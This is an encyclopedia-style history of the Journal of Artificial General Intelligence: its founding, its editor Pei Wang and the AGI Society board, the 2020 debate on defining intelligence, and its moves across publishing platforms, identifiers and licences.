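# The Journal of Artificial General Intelligence: founding, editors and publishing history

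## How the journal was founded, 2008 to 2009

The Journal of Artificial General Intelligence (JAGI) is a small academic journal for research on machines with general-purpose intelligence comparable to that of the human mind. It is peer-reviewed and free to read online. The Artificial General Intelligence Society, a US non-profit, owns the journal, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, edits it. Submissions opened in September 2008, and the first issue is dated December 2009. By then the people behind the journal had already named their field, held a workshop and started an annual conference, and most of JAGI's distinctive features come from those earlier efforts.

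### What the founders meant by AGI

Many researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) regard it as the original artificial intelligence (AI), with the "G" added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that took over the name. According to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, AI began with the "thinking machine" as its ultimate goal, but several ambitious projects failed to reach it. In the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the problem had proved so hard, mainstream researchers moved to single-domain problems and special-purpose solutions, which AGI researchers call "narrow AI". Wang thinks this shift left the field as a set of loosely related subfields without a common foundation.

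This is an insider's history, though Wang acknowledges that some people approved of the turn to narrow problems and others disapproved. Wang had also been arguing for a reversal before an AGI community existed. In March 2006, Wang urged the field in *Artificial Intelligence* to work on general-purpose systems that adapt to their environment and cope with insufficient knowledge and resources.

Researchers only partly agree on what "general" means. Wang and Ben Goertzel, the AI entrepreneur who did most to organise the field, wrote in 2007 that an AGI need not be able to solve every problem but should have "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Five years later, their *What Is the Matter Here?* gave a similar rough definition of intelligence as a general-purpose capability that includes generalising to fundamentally new areas. Some researchers mean a system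 that can solve whatever humans can solve. Others mean one that can solve all computable problems, which is roughly the ambition of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer can run. Wang's program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), fits a third reading, in which the system can at least try any problem it can represent.

The journal's name came from a book that Goertzel began assembling around 2002, with chapters from researchers whose projects aimed at general intelligence. He told Muehlhauser, in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that his working title was "Real AI", but he found it too edgy because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought the phrase lacked pizazz but used it anyway. He learned afterwards that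 Mark Gubrud had already used it in passing in an article about future technologies. The book, which Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2006.

### From Bethesda to Memphis

Goertzel acknowledges that a main goal in building a community was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers for his own projects. In 2005 he started working with Bruce Klein, a futurist whose chief interest was human immortality, and asked him to find investors. Klein had little success and decided that artificial general intelligence needed a higher profile first, so they organised a workshop. They made it free to draw the right people and covered the expenses themselves, with Klein paying the larger share.

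The workshop met on 20 and 21 May 2006. Its location is Washington DC according to the proceedings, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel and Wang (2007), but Goertzel places it in Bethesda, a Maryland suburb of the city. Around 40 researchers attended. Goertzel left convinced that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even projects under way, but kept quiet because they feared for their reputations. He drew his guests from his own social network, so the meeting is not evidence of how common such researchers were. His conviction does explain why he and his colleagues then created places where that work could appear in public.

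In his preface to the proceedings, on IOS Press' page for *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel wrote that the "AGI Winter" was thawing. As evidence, he made a comparison with the first book, which was written mostly in 2002 and 2003 and contained mathematical theory that assumed near-infinite computing power, some theory of intelligence, and descriptions of early-stage projects. By 2006 there were enough detailed designs for a chapter comparing four of them.

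A full conference followed from 1 to 3 March 2008 at the University of Memphis, in cooperation with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the mainstream field's scientific society. Goertzel had announced it in April 2007 in *Artificial General Intelligence 2008 Conference*, hoping it would play a major role in establishing AGI as a coherent field. Klein (2007) sent out the call for papers, *Artificial General Intelligence Conference*, which invited symbolic, connectionist, evolutionary, robotic, mathematical and integrative work, and any approaches "that the conference organizers have never heard of!"

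The meeting, known as AGI-08, drew the variety of work the organisers had asked for. Its website lists 32 full-length papers, nine short position statements and nine workshop papers, which make 50, though the heading gives 49. John Laird wrote about extending Soar, a long-running model of the human cognitive system. Sergey Pankov proposed a computable approximation to AIXI, and Ronald Arkin described ethical controls for robots that use lethal force. Wang edited the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* (IOS Press, 2008), with Goertzel and Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis. In their preface, they said the response was stronger than they had expected and hoped that such meetings would help a research community organise itself. Wang's journal was taking submissions less than seven months later.

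### Opening for submissions

JAGI began accepting submissions on 30 September 2008, according to a two-sentence notice posted on 6 October by Peter Suber (Suber, 2008). Suber, a philosopher and well-known advocate of open access, kept a log of new open-access ventures. Unlike many open-access journals, JAGI did not charge authors to make their articles free to read, and it gave them "a choice between traditional and open peer review".

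In traditional review, an editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists, who report in confidence and normally stay anonymous to the author, and then decides based on their reports. Open review is less secret. Depending on the journal, the referees may sign their reports, the reports may be published with the article, or any interested reader may comment on the manuscript. Suber did not specify which of these JAGI would offer. Open review was an unusual option in 2008, and there is no evidence that any author chose it. The listings for the first issue don't show how each article was reviewed, and the journal's present description mentions only that it is "peer-reviewed".

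The conference became an early source of manuscripts for the journal. The second meeting, AGI-09, took place in Arlington, Virginia, from 6 to 9 March 2009, again in cooperation with AAAI. Its last day was given to a workshop, *The Future of AI*, on how success in building AGI would affect society and the economy. The programme included talks on robot ethics and a planned panel on whether AI progress might suddenly accelerate out of control. In their call for the workshop, the organisers promised to publish the papers in an online proceedings and consider them for JAGI. None of the speakers on the workshop's programme wrote for the journal's first issue, but some contributors to the main conference did.

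### The first issue

Volume 1, number 1 has 61 pages and four items, according to the contents list in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 1*. The issue opens with Wang's two-page editorial on what set the journal apart, *What Makes JAGI Special* (2009), followed by three research articles.

The first is *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009), by Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, the originator of AIXI. Hutter argues that a learning agent can work out which features of its experience matter, given a formal criterion for comparing the candidates. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes the result and collects occasional rewards. The best-understood methods assume a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next. Raw experience rarely meets this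 condition, so designers usually have to craft a suitable summary of it by hand. Hutter treats the summary as a function, Φ, that turns the agent's whole history into a state. The current board is enough for chess against an unchanging opponent, and two successive snapshots are enough for moving bodies in classical physics. Keeping the entire history always works in principle, but it leaves the agent with far too much to learn from. Hutter therefore scores each candidate Φ by how compactly the states and rewards it produces can be encoded, and has the agent search for one that allows a short encoding.

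Hutter's article also gives the issue's most exact statement of the AGI idea. Hutter describes narrow AI as dealing with environments that the designer knows or essentially knows, or that belong to a small class such as elevator control. The goal of AGI is an agent that earns high reward over its lifetime with as few assumptions about its environment as possible.

In the second article, *Formalization of Evidence*, Wang (2009) argues that a system open to new evidence should attach at least two numbers to each belief. If one coin has landed heads in two of four tosses and another in 2,000 of 4,000, the estimated chance of heads is one half for both, but the next toss should shift the first estimate far more than the second. Wang compares several ways of recording that difference, including the one NARS uses.

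The third, by Bill Hibbard, challenges a proposal from within the community. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) had distilled informal definitions of intelligence into a single equation for arbitrary machines. It scores an agent by the rewards it can expect across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. An environment is simpler if the shortest program that produces it is shorter, but that length depends on which universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) runs the program. In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2009) shows that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is restricted. Hibbard then adapts the measure to simpler, finite machines and proves a "no free lunch" result. Theorems of this kind state that no method beats any other when results are averaged evenly over all possible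 problems.

Two of these three articles grew out of AGI-09. Hutter notes that a shorter version of the article appeared in the conference proceedings. Hibbard had presented a paper there on the same problem as the journal article, *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009). Hibbard had finished an extended version under the same title in December 2008, and its abstract is nearly identical to that of the journal article. One practical use for a journal may have been to publish longer papers. The AGI-09 *Call For Papers* allowed six pages for a full-length paper, and Hutter's article in JAGI runs to 22.

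The issue is weaker evidence of outside demand, because every author came from the circle that had founded the conference, even though the call for submissions had gone out almost 15 months earlier. Wang wrote two of the four items and 31 of the 61 pages. Hibbard had presented at Memphis, and Hutter had refereed papers for that meeting before co-chairing the programme committee of the next one. But a new journal in a tiny field has to start with people its editors know, and Goertzel recalled that Wang had chosen early on to put quality ahead of quantity.

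### Why not an existing journal?

AI already had well-established journals in 2008, and a sceptic could fairly ask why general intelligence needed its own. Wang and Goertzel had addressed a version of this objection, "AGI is already included in the current AI", among other doubts in the 2006 workshop volume.

According to the aims and scope on the publisher's page for the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence (JAGI), building a general-purpose system raises very different problems from building a special-purpose one, so the journal puts the long-term potential of research ahead of immediate applications. A paper on one component of an AGI system is welcome if it explains how the component bears on intelligence as a whole, by addressing whether the technique is general, whether others can extend it and whether it will scale. JAGI's authors have to explain what a method contributes to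 a complete mind, even if it does not yet beat its rivals at a given task, which a referee at a conventional journal might ask about.

The second commitment is openness to all technical traditions. Because the research is still at an early stage, the editors encourage symbolic, connectionist, statistical, evolutionary, robotic and information-theoretic approaches, and hybrids of these. The list closely matches Klein's call for the Memphis conference. Goertzel had kept the conferences neutral about method because he thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tied the goal too closely to particular methods.

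These aims probably go back to the journal's early years, although the page is current. An undated entry in the directory Chatbots.org, *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, has nearly the same sentences about long-term potential and intelligence as a whole. The entry describes the journal as "supported by" the AGI research community, whereas the publisher's page names the AGI Society as owner. This difference suggests that the entry is older.

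Wang explains the founding more bluntly. He says mainstream AI did not widely accept the AGI perspective at the time, so these researchers organised their own conferences and launched their own journal. This is true, but the mainstream had not shut them out. Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2004 article in *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's leading journals, and others in specialist journals in 2005 and 2007. AAAI let both of the first two conferences use its name, and Goertzel later co-wrote a paper on AGI for its magazine. The better argument for JAGI is that researchers publishing elsewhere had to justify the aim of general intelligence each time to referees who might not share it, whereas in JAGI they could take that aim for granted. The drawback was that their papers mainly reached readers who already agreed with it.

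### Two founding years

The journal's founding can be dated to 2008 or 2009, depending on whether one counts from its opening to authors or from its first issue. Suber described JAGI as a new journal in October 2008, when it had an editorial policy and was taking manuscripts but had published nothing. Wang writes that the community launched it in 2009, the year of volume 1. The publisher's site gives the first issue's articles an online date of 23 November 2011, nearly two years after the date on the issue.

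## The editors, the board and the AGI Society

### Wang, Goertzel and the editorial board

Pei Wang has edited JAGI from the start. Digital Futures, the Stockholm research centre where he spent the autumn of 2022, calls him the journal's "founding Chief Executive Editor" in its profile *Pei Wang*, so there was presumably no chief editor before him. The publisher's page for the journal listed him as editor-in-chief in April 2026, and the AGI Society's *Leadership & Board* page still listed him as "Journal Editor" in September 2026. None of these pages lists a co-editor.

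The AGI Society's *Governance* page lists Ben Goertzel as chair of the board of directors and of the conference's steering committee, and Wang as vice chair and chief editor of the journal. The two have edited several books together. Wang has also helped to organise several of the conferences, but there is no sign that Goertzel has a comparable role at JAGI.

The rest of the editorial board is harder to identify. The journal's page names only Wang and links to a separate list of the full board. Biographical notes describe Christian Lebiere, a cognitive scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as a founding member of the journal, which might mean that he sat on its first board or only that he helped start it. Marcus Hutter, Kristinn Thórisson, Joscha Bach and Matt Iklé sit on the Society's board of directors. That does not make them editors, because directors are responsible for the organisation,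 while an editorial board advises a journal and often referees for it.

### How the Society came to own the journal

The AGI Society, which owns the journal, is a non-profit registered in Delaware. It was founded about three years after the journal, and its first board took office shortly afterwards, in September 2011. Six of the eight original directors were still serving in 2026, and they made up the entire board.

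| Director | First board, September 2011 | Board in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Goertzel | Chair | Chair |
| Pei Wang | Vice chair | Vice chair |
| Matt Iklé | Treasurer | Treasurer |
| Joscha Bach | Secretary | Director |
| Marcus Hutter | Director | Director |
| Kristinn Thórisson | Director | Director |
| Itamar Arel | Director | Not listed |
| Moshe Looks | Director | Not listed |

The *Governance* page does not explain how the Society came to own JAGI. Most likely the people who had been informally running the journal set up a legal body and put the journal and the conference under it. Two details fit this account, though neither proves when ownership changed. In the undated entry on Chatbots.org, the AGI research community only "supported" the journal, which would make sense if the entry was written before 2011, when the Society did not yet exist. The publisher's online date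 for the first issue's articles is about two months after the first board took office.

One of the AGI Society's stated aims is to produce publications, and JAGI is its journal of record. The Society tells donors that their money supports the journal and the conference, although its fundraisers misnamed the journal when they asked for help with the "Journal of Artificial General Research".

A learned society that owns a journal can normally act as a check on the editor because it can appoint someone else. That check looks weak here because Wang is vice chair of the board that would presumably make the appointment, and several of his fellow directors have written for him.

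### Editors as authors

Wang had two items in the first issue of his own journal, and his *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 31-page article from 2012, in an issue on programs that write or modify themselves. He also co-wrote that issue's editorial with Thórisson and two others. Thórisson had co-written a 30-page review of cognitive architectures in the previous issue, and Hutter had first published in the journal in volume 1.

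Editors of small specialist journals often write for them, because few people work on the subject. A colleague usually handles the manuscript so that the author does not pick the referees. The clearest test of how JAGI deals with this problem came in 2019, when a 37-page article by its editor, Wang, took up a whole issue, according to dblp's contents list for *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 10*. Wang submitted the article on 29 March, and it appeared on 19 August, a week after its acceptance. The publisher's record includes those dates but not the name of the editor who handled the article.

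### What Wang proposed

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) tried to settle what the field is about, arguing that a definition steers research and that AI needs a better one. In a draft of the article, Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets a goal for a project. The dictionary definition of AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. Wang thinks that is good enough for a journal reviewer deciding whether a submission is in scope, but that it would lead a research project into chaos.

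He judges working definitions by four criteria, adapted from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work on probability. A definition should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be simple. To meet the first criterion, a definition of intelligence has to apply to an average human being, but it can't depend on human biology or history, because that would exclude all animals and machines. It also shouldn't be so broad that an ordinary sorting program counts.

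Wang then compares definitions in a simple formal scheme. He describes any agent by three sequences: what it perceives (P), the internal states it passes through (S) and the actions it takes (A). A definition of AI is then a view about how a computer C has to resemble a human H. The most literal view asks for a simulated brain, with similarity in all three:

P_C ≈ P_H, S_C ≈ S_H, A_C ≈ A_H

Other definitions drop some of these requirements or make them more abstract. Wang bases his on a general principle that people and machines could share. He counts an information-processing system as intelligent if it can "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

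*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022), a paper on testing such systems, defines "insufficient" as finite, open and working in real time. A finite system has limited memory and processing speed. An open one may meet things it was not prepared for, and one that works in real time can get a new task at any moment, with a deadline. An emergency room doctor works under these conditions, but a sorting program does not, because its programmer has supplied a complete method in advance. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang's online account of his ideas, justifies the restriction on the grounds that every real system works under these limits, whatever an idealised model may assume. AIXI is an idealised model that does not assume them.

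*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that Wang uses "adapt" to mean the effort more than the result. An intelligent system makes the fullest use of its knowledge and resources, but it may still fail.

None of this was new to the community. Legg and Hutter had included an almost identical sentence by Wang in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), alongside their own definition, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The collection appeared in the workshop volume that Goertzel and Wang edited.

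### The commentaries of 2020

JAGI followed the article with an issue of invited responses. Its guest editors were Thórisson, Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis; Monett and Lewis had published a survey of definitions of intelligence in 2018. The commentators sent in their pieces in the autumn of 2019, and the editors accepted several on 7 November. Wang then wrote a 14-page reply. *Special Issue “On Defining Artificial Intelligence”* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) went online on 3 March 2020 as a single 100-page item with 25 named contributors.

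The list includes Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning; Shane Legg of DeepMind; and François Chollet, then at Google. John Laird, who had presented Soar at the Memphis conference, also took part. One name is in doubt, because the publisher lists John Fox where dblp's *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 11* lists John F. Sowa.

Much of the disagreement was about whether intelligence should depend on what a system can do. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) agreed with Wang that intelligence is more than task success, since a nematode worm thrives by having simple goals in a stable environment. But they worried that his definition excludes two kinds of intelligent system.

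Crosby and Shevlin describe a "Resilient Expert", which has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short of either. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the sun, polarised light and a record of their own movements. They also describe a "Fragile Genius", such as a composer of brilliant symphonies who can't reliably feed or clothe themselves. They add that most people in modern societies are fragile in this way, because they would struggle to find food or shelter without the technology around them. They wanted the definition to give more weight to the difficulty of a system's tasks and its success at them.

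The bee is a weaker example than the composer. Wang had already said that insufficiency applies to a system's overall situation and not to every task, so a bee that navigates easily might still lack knowledge elsewhere. Crosby and Shevlin recognized this, so they imagined an expert with plentiful knowledge and resources in every domain. A defender of Wang could also answer the composer example by saying that writing a new symphony means working out something one doesn't yet know how to do.

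Sutton also put goals first. According to an online summary of his commentary, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, he started from McCarthy's phrase "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" and asked what it means to have a goal. In his view, a system achieves goals if people understand it better through its outcomes than through its workings, so the answer depends on the observer. Someone who lives with a thermostat may find it useful to think of it as trying to keep the room warm, while the person repairing it thinks about the mechanism.

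Legg's earlier definition with Hutter is on this side of the argument. Chollet's views were closer to Wang's. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he had written that there was no scientific consensus on a definition, and that an intelligent agent should adapt to "unknown unknowns" across tasks that nobody specified beforehand.

*Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (Thórisson, 2020) objected to the word "adaptation" in Wang's definition. Thórisson observed that sand adapts to the shape of a bucket and species adapt by natural selection, but neither process resembles thought. In his view, thinking involves reasoning from models built out of experience, and nobody can give evolution an arbitrary goal. He therefore proposed that the adaptation must be "discretionarily constrained", meaning that the agent or someone else can place limits on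 it at will. For example, an intelligent agent can do the dishes without breaking them, or do them before noon. With that amendment, Thórisson considered Wang's definition the most important so far, because it identifies the ability to figure out new things, which conventional software lacks.

William Rapaport (2020), a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, objected in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that Wang's article, despite its title, defined intelligence but not "artificial". He preferred to call the field "computational cognition", the branch of computer science that studies how much of cognition is computable. He also rejected Wang's contrast between intelligence and ordinary programming, because AI researchers have always used heuristics, and a heuristic is a definite algorithm whose answer is good enough for the problem at hand. Wang worried that this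 approach would split the field into unconnected pieces. Rapaport was not very concerned, since separate modules could work under a central coordinator and fragmentation has not done much harm to mathematics and physics.

Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepted Wang's sentence as one definition among many but not as *the* definition, because he favours a "big tent" in which researchers with different aims share a field. Wang had argued that policymakers need a clear definition. Stone replied that AI is not one thing, and that governments should regulate particular uses sector by sector. He also argued that a definition that takes two and a half pages to explain is not very exact, though exactness was one of Wang's own criteria. Thórisson worried instead that short working definitions tend to leave out something essential.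 This may be the more useful criticism, because the key terms do need those pages of explanation, and Wang's preference for simplicity keeps that explanation out of the definition itself.

### A field reviewing itself?

One can read the episode as a small field reviewing itself. Wang filled one issue of his journal with his own definition, and most of an issue in the next volume was commentary on it. Thórisson, who helped run the discussion, was a fellow director of the Society and had co-written a conference paper with Wang that year. He also contributed the most favourable commentary, and its first page lists him among its editors. Bach, another director, also wrote one. Few researchers could get so many colleagues to respond at length to a single paper, and Wang's position surely helped.

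But the format also exposed Wang to public criticism. If Rapaport had been an anonymous referee, his objection would have gone to an editor and perhaps no further. Wang did not edit the commentaries on his own work, and two of the three people who did were not directors of the Society. Some of the contributors had little reason to flatter him. Stone even wrote that he saw no need to separate AGI, the journal's subject, from AI.

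The first reading seems fairer to the article that prompted the special issue, and the second to the special issue itself. Readers can't tell from commentary published afterward whether Wang's manuscript was scrutinized as closely as a stranger's would have been. But the commentary does help them judge the article, which matters more for a conceptual proposal than for an experiment whose data they cannot see.

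The debate did not produce agreement. *On the universal definition of intelligence* places Wang's definition among the closest to a consensus, but this overstates its support, since many of the invited experts wanted to change it. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel also treats Wang's approach as one of several. He notes that it does not explicitly include a mind fundamentally transforming itself, though adaptation might lead to that.

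## Publishers, platforms and open-access terms

JAGI has had one editor since 2008, but bibliographies and library catalogues have linked it to De Gruyter, De Gruyter Open, Sciendo and now Paradigm Publishing Services. Judging by the records, the journal has moved only once, in about 2011, from its own website to a commercial platform. It stayed with the business behind that platform when the business later changed its owner and name.

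### From its own site to Versita

The journal began on a website under the name AGI-Network. *Cognitive Architectures, Model Comparison and AGI* (Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick, 2010) is an editorial that introduced a special issue during that period. Its header lists the volume, page numbers, a submission date of 24 November 2010 and a copyright notice for AGI-Network, but no commercial publisher, which is typical of a community-published journal.

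A year later the articles were on a publisher's platform. Wang's 2009 editorial and *Cognitive Architectures, Model Comparison and AGI*, an editorial from a different volume, both went online there in November 2011. The most likely explanation is that someone loaded the back issues together.

That publisher was almost certainly Versita, a Warsaw company that sold publishing services to learned societies, although its name appears on neither editorial's page. The articles' identifiers, discussed below, follow Versita's pattern, and the dates also fit. Versita opened its platform for open-access journals in 2010, and nearly 200 were on it by spring 2012, according to Library Journal's *Versita to Launch 100 Open Access Journals* (2012). JAGI's back issues went online about seven weeks before De Gruyter, a much older academic publisher in Berlin, announced it was buying Versita.

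### One business under several names

De Gruyter (2012) announced on 9 January that it had bought Versita, which hosted JAGI. It kept Versita's entire staff, put the founder, Jacek Ciesielski, in charge of open access, and planned to merge Versita's journals into its own website that year. A bibliography record for the editorial by Lebiere and colleagues links to a JAGI section on De Gruyter's site, so JAGI was among the journals that moved. Some accounts of the journal mention this "move to De Gruyter", but there is no sign that the journal itself changed owners.

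The Versita name disappeared two years later. Price (2014) reported in *Scholarly Publishing* that De Gruyter gathered all its open-access publishing under a new imprint, De Gruyter Open, in January 2014. The imprint combined Versita's list with De Gruyter's own open-access titles and had more than 350 journals.

De Gruyter later moved the open-access journals whose peer review it organised into its main editorial operations. Ciesielski took over a separate unit for outside clients' content, "for which De Gruyter does not provide or organise peer review", according to Knowledgespeak's *De Gruyter announces structural changes, reorganises management of open access business*. JAGI, which had its own editor and board, was among the client journals. The integration took place in 2017, and the services unit then became Sciendo, a wholly owned subsidiary with its own editorial, production and marketing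 staff, according to STM Publishing News' *De Gruyter launches Sciendo*. STM (2018), the publishers' trade association, carried the launch announcement on 14 May 2018.

For libraries, JAGI's "move to Sciendo" amounted to a new brand and a new web address. Ex Libris, which makes software that libraries use to keep track of their electronic journals, told customers in *360 KB* (2018) that on 20 August it would rename its De Gruyter Open database "Sciendo" and replace the De Gruyter web addresses. The database's contents and internal code would stay the same. The Society for Scholarly Publishing's *Publishing houses cooperate to help accelerate the transformation towards open access* likewise treats Sciendo as the current name of the company De Gruyter bought in 2012.

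On 31 October 2023, De Gruyter (2023) created Paradigm Publishing Services, a division that brought together Sciendo, Ubiquity, which is another open-access provider, and a group that distributes university-press books. Sciendo's platform has operated as Paradigm since 1 October 2025, according to *Transition from Sciendo to Paradigm* (2025), published by a Slovak journal on the platform. A new website, Reference Global, replaced Sciendo's and hosts more than 400 active open-access journals, according to Knowledgespeak's *Paradigm launches new research content platform, Reference Global*. Paradigm Publishing Services now belongs to De Gruyter Brill, formed when De Gruyter took over the Dutch publisher Brill.

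### What the article identifiers show

JAGI's article identifiers record some of this history, but they are easy to misread. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent reference number for a document. A registration agency assigns the prefix, the part before the slash, to an organisation, which then writes the suffix, the part after the slash, however it likes. If an article moves to another website, its publisher updates the address linked to the DOI. The DOI stays the same, so readers can still use it to find the article.

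Four of the journal's DOIs show the pattern:

| DOI | Date of the issue or article | Name of the host business when the article went online |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2478/v10229-011-0001-9 | December 2009, online November 2011 | Versita |
| 10.2478/jagi-2014-0001 | December 2014 | De Gruyter Open |
| 10.1515/jagi-2016-0001 | 2016 | De Gruyter Open |
| 10.2478/jagi-2019-0002 | August 2019 | Sciendo |

JAGI's DOI prefix changed from Versita's 10.2478 to De Gruyter's 10.1515 between 2014 and 2016, and had changed back by 2019. De Gruyter controlled both prefixes, and it probably used its main one for a few years, then went back to the old one after it set up Sciendo as a separate operation. The journal did not leave Versita for De Gruyter and then return, because De Gruyter had owned Versita since 2012 and had retired its name in 2014.

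The suffixes need similar care. In the first DOI, "v10229" looks like Versita's code for the journal. The "011" may refer to 2011 as the year in which Versita set up the journal, but it is not the year of each article. It matches the first DOI's online date, but it also appears in the identifiers for the December 2012 issue, whose editorial, *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2013), went online on 4 January 2013. A change of owner also need not show up in a DOI, since De Gruyter had owned Versita for a year by the time of that issue.

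Wang's 2009 editorial has the running number 0001 and the 2010 editorial by Lebiere and colleagues has 0006, so the count continued from one volume to the next, as it would if someone had registered the back issues in a batch. By the time of Goertzel's survey of the field in December 2014, the journal's initials and the year had replaced the old code. This change in numbering is not evidence of a new publisher.

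DOIs are good evidence of which business registered an article, and they are the main reason to think Versita was JAGI's first outside host. They don't show who owned the journal or when it signed a contract. They also don't reliably date an article, because a publisher can register an article years after it first appeared, as happened with volume 1.

### Owner, publisher and service partner

The AGI Society owns and publishes JAGI, and Paradigm is its service partner. A journal's owner controls its title and can normally move it to another company. The publisher issues the journal and is responsible for it. A service partner runs the website, registers the DOIs and gets the articles into library systems. Much of the confusion comes from using "publisher" for all three roles.

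The Journal of Artificial General Intelligence page on Reference Global names the AGI Society as publisher, "in partnership with" Paradigm, and the wording was the same for the latest issue, *Volume 16 (2026): Issue 1 (May 2026)*. Springer, a commercial publisher, brings out the conference proceedings, according to the Society's *Publications* page.

Paradigm Publishing Services calls its role "supportive, but never directive". It provides each publication with technical infrastructure, advice and a customer-service contact, while its clients decide on editorial policy and what their journal pages contain. The company wrote this description for potential customers, and JAGI's own contract isn't public, but the description is consistent with De Gruyter's earlier decision to keep journals it did not referee in a separate unit. The De Gruyter name therefore doesn't guarantee JAGI's peer review,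 which is the responsibility of Wang and the editorial board.

Other databases do not separate these roles clearly. The aggregator ScienceGate lists the publisher as "De Gruyter Open Sp. z o.o.", a Polish limited company, although its page for the journal includes articles from 2021, three years after Sciendo replaced that brand. The journal's own platform is also unreliable for the early years. It names the AGI Society as publisher of the 2009 editorial, but the Society did not exist then. Somebody must have added the name later, probably when the back issues went online.

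### Fees and who pays them

JAGI charged authors nothing when it opened. Its current page does not mention a fee, so there probably still isn't one, but the omission is weak evidence. Pashaei and Morrison surveyed De Gruyter's open-access list in *De Gruyter and Sciendo Open Access journals expanding in 2019* and found that 57 per cent of the De Gruyter and Sciendo journals charged no author fees, but they could not determine whether many of the others did. Authors would be wise to ask before submitting. The JAGI page gives a rejection rate of more than 30 per cent, so the journal could accept nearly 70 per cent of manuscripts.

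If readers and authors don't pay for the platform, the AGI Society most likely does, because Versita and its successors have sold journal hosting to societies and the Society raises donations for the journal. Neither the Society nor the publisher has disclosed a price. The platform may well be the journal's largest expense, since editors and referees at small journals usually work unpaid.

### What readers may do with an article

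Readers have never had to pay for JAGI, but their right to reuse its articles has changed. The 2010 editorial by Lebiere and colleagues is marked "All rights reserved", so republishing it would normally have required permission from AGI-Network, the copyright holder. In its early years JAGI was therefore free of charge but not "free of most copyright and licensing restrictions", and Suber, whose log announced the journal in 2008, described the open-access movement as aiming for both.

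Authors now keep the copyright and release their articles under a Creative Commons licence, a standard public permission that spares readers from having to ask. The version on Lebiere's *Special Issue on the Exploration of Cognitive Architectures Editorial* (2025) is CC BY-NC-ND 4.0. The letters stand for three conditions:

- **BY (attribution):** anyone who shares the article must credit the author.
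- **NC (non-commercial):** nobody may use it mainly for commercial gain.
- **ND (no derivatives):** nobody may share an altered version.

A lecturer can therefore post the complete article for a class, and a library can keep a copy online. Selling the article in an anthology or posting a translation, even a free one, requires permission. The licence does not affect uses that copyright law already allows, such as short quotations in a review.

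This is one of the more restrictive Creative Commons licences. According to Price, it was the usual licence at De Gruyter Open in 2014, although authors and partner institutions could pick a looser one. The Society may have accepted the default rather than chosen the licence on principle. The terms for older articles are less clear, because the platform's pages for the 2009 and 2012 editorials mention a "Creative Commons License" without specifying which one. Someone who wants to translate or adapt an early article should ask its author.

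### Indexing

Indexing helps researchers find an article, and at some universities it affects whether the article counts towards promotion. In 2012 Library Journal reported that two major indexing services, PubMed and Thomson Scientific, covered Versita's open-access platform. But these services select journals individually, so this doesn't show that either included JAGI. The journal's current page lists no indexes.

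The bibliography dblp and ScienceGate both cover the journal. ScienceGate gives it an h-index of 9, meaning that nine of its articles have at least nine citations each in ScienceGate's data. A listing in either is not evidence that JAGI has passed the selection process of Scopus or Web of Science, the two indexes that universities most often use to assess research. Paradigm tells its clients what the indexing services require but leaves it to the editors to act on those requirements.

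## How much the journal has published, and how regularly

From December 2009 to the end of 2025, JAGI published 22 issues with about 63 items, or roughly 3.7 items a year. This counts everything listed separately in a table of contents, including editorials. The first four volumes, which run to 2013, contain 32 of the items, just over half. There was no volume in 2011 or 2024.

The years in this table are the ones printed on the issues, which are often not the years in which the articles appeared.

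| Year | Volume | Issues | Items | Special-issue theme (items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1 | 1 | 4 | – |
| 2010 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Cognitive architectures and model comparison (7) |
| 2011 | – | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2012 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Self-programming (5) |
| 2013 | 4 | 3 | 12 | Conceptual commitments of AGI systems (2); brain emulation and connectomics (8) |
| 2014 | 5 | 1 | 2 | – |
| 2015 | 6 | 1 | 7 | Computational creativity (7), not labelled as a special issue |
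| 2016 | 7 | 1 | 2 | – |
| 2017 | 8 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2018 | 9 | 1 | Probably 3 | – |
| 2019 | 10 | 2 | 3 | – |
| 2020 | 11 | 2 | 4 | Defining artificial intelligence (1) |
| 2021 | 12 | 1 | 4 | – |
| 2022 | 13 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2023 | 14 | 1 | 2 | – |
| 2024 | – | 0 | 0 | – |
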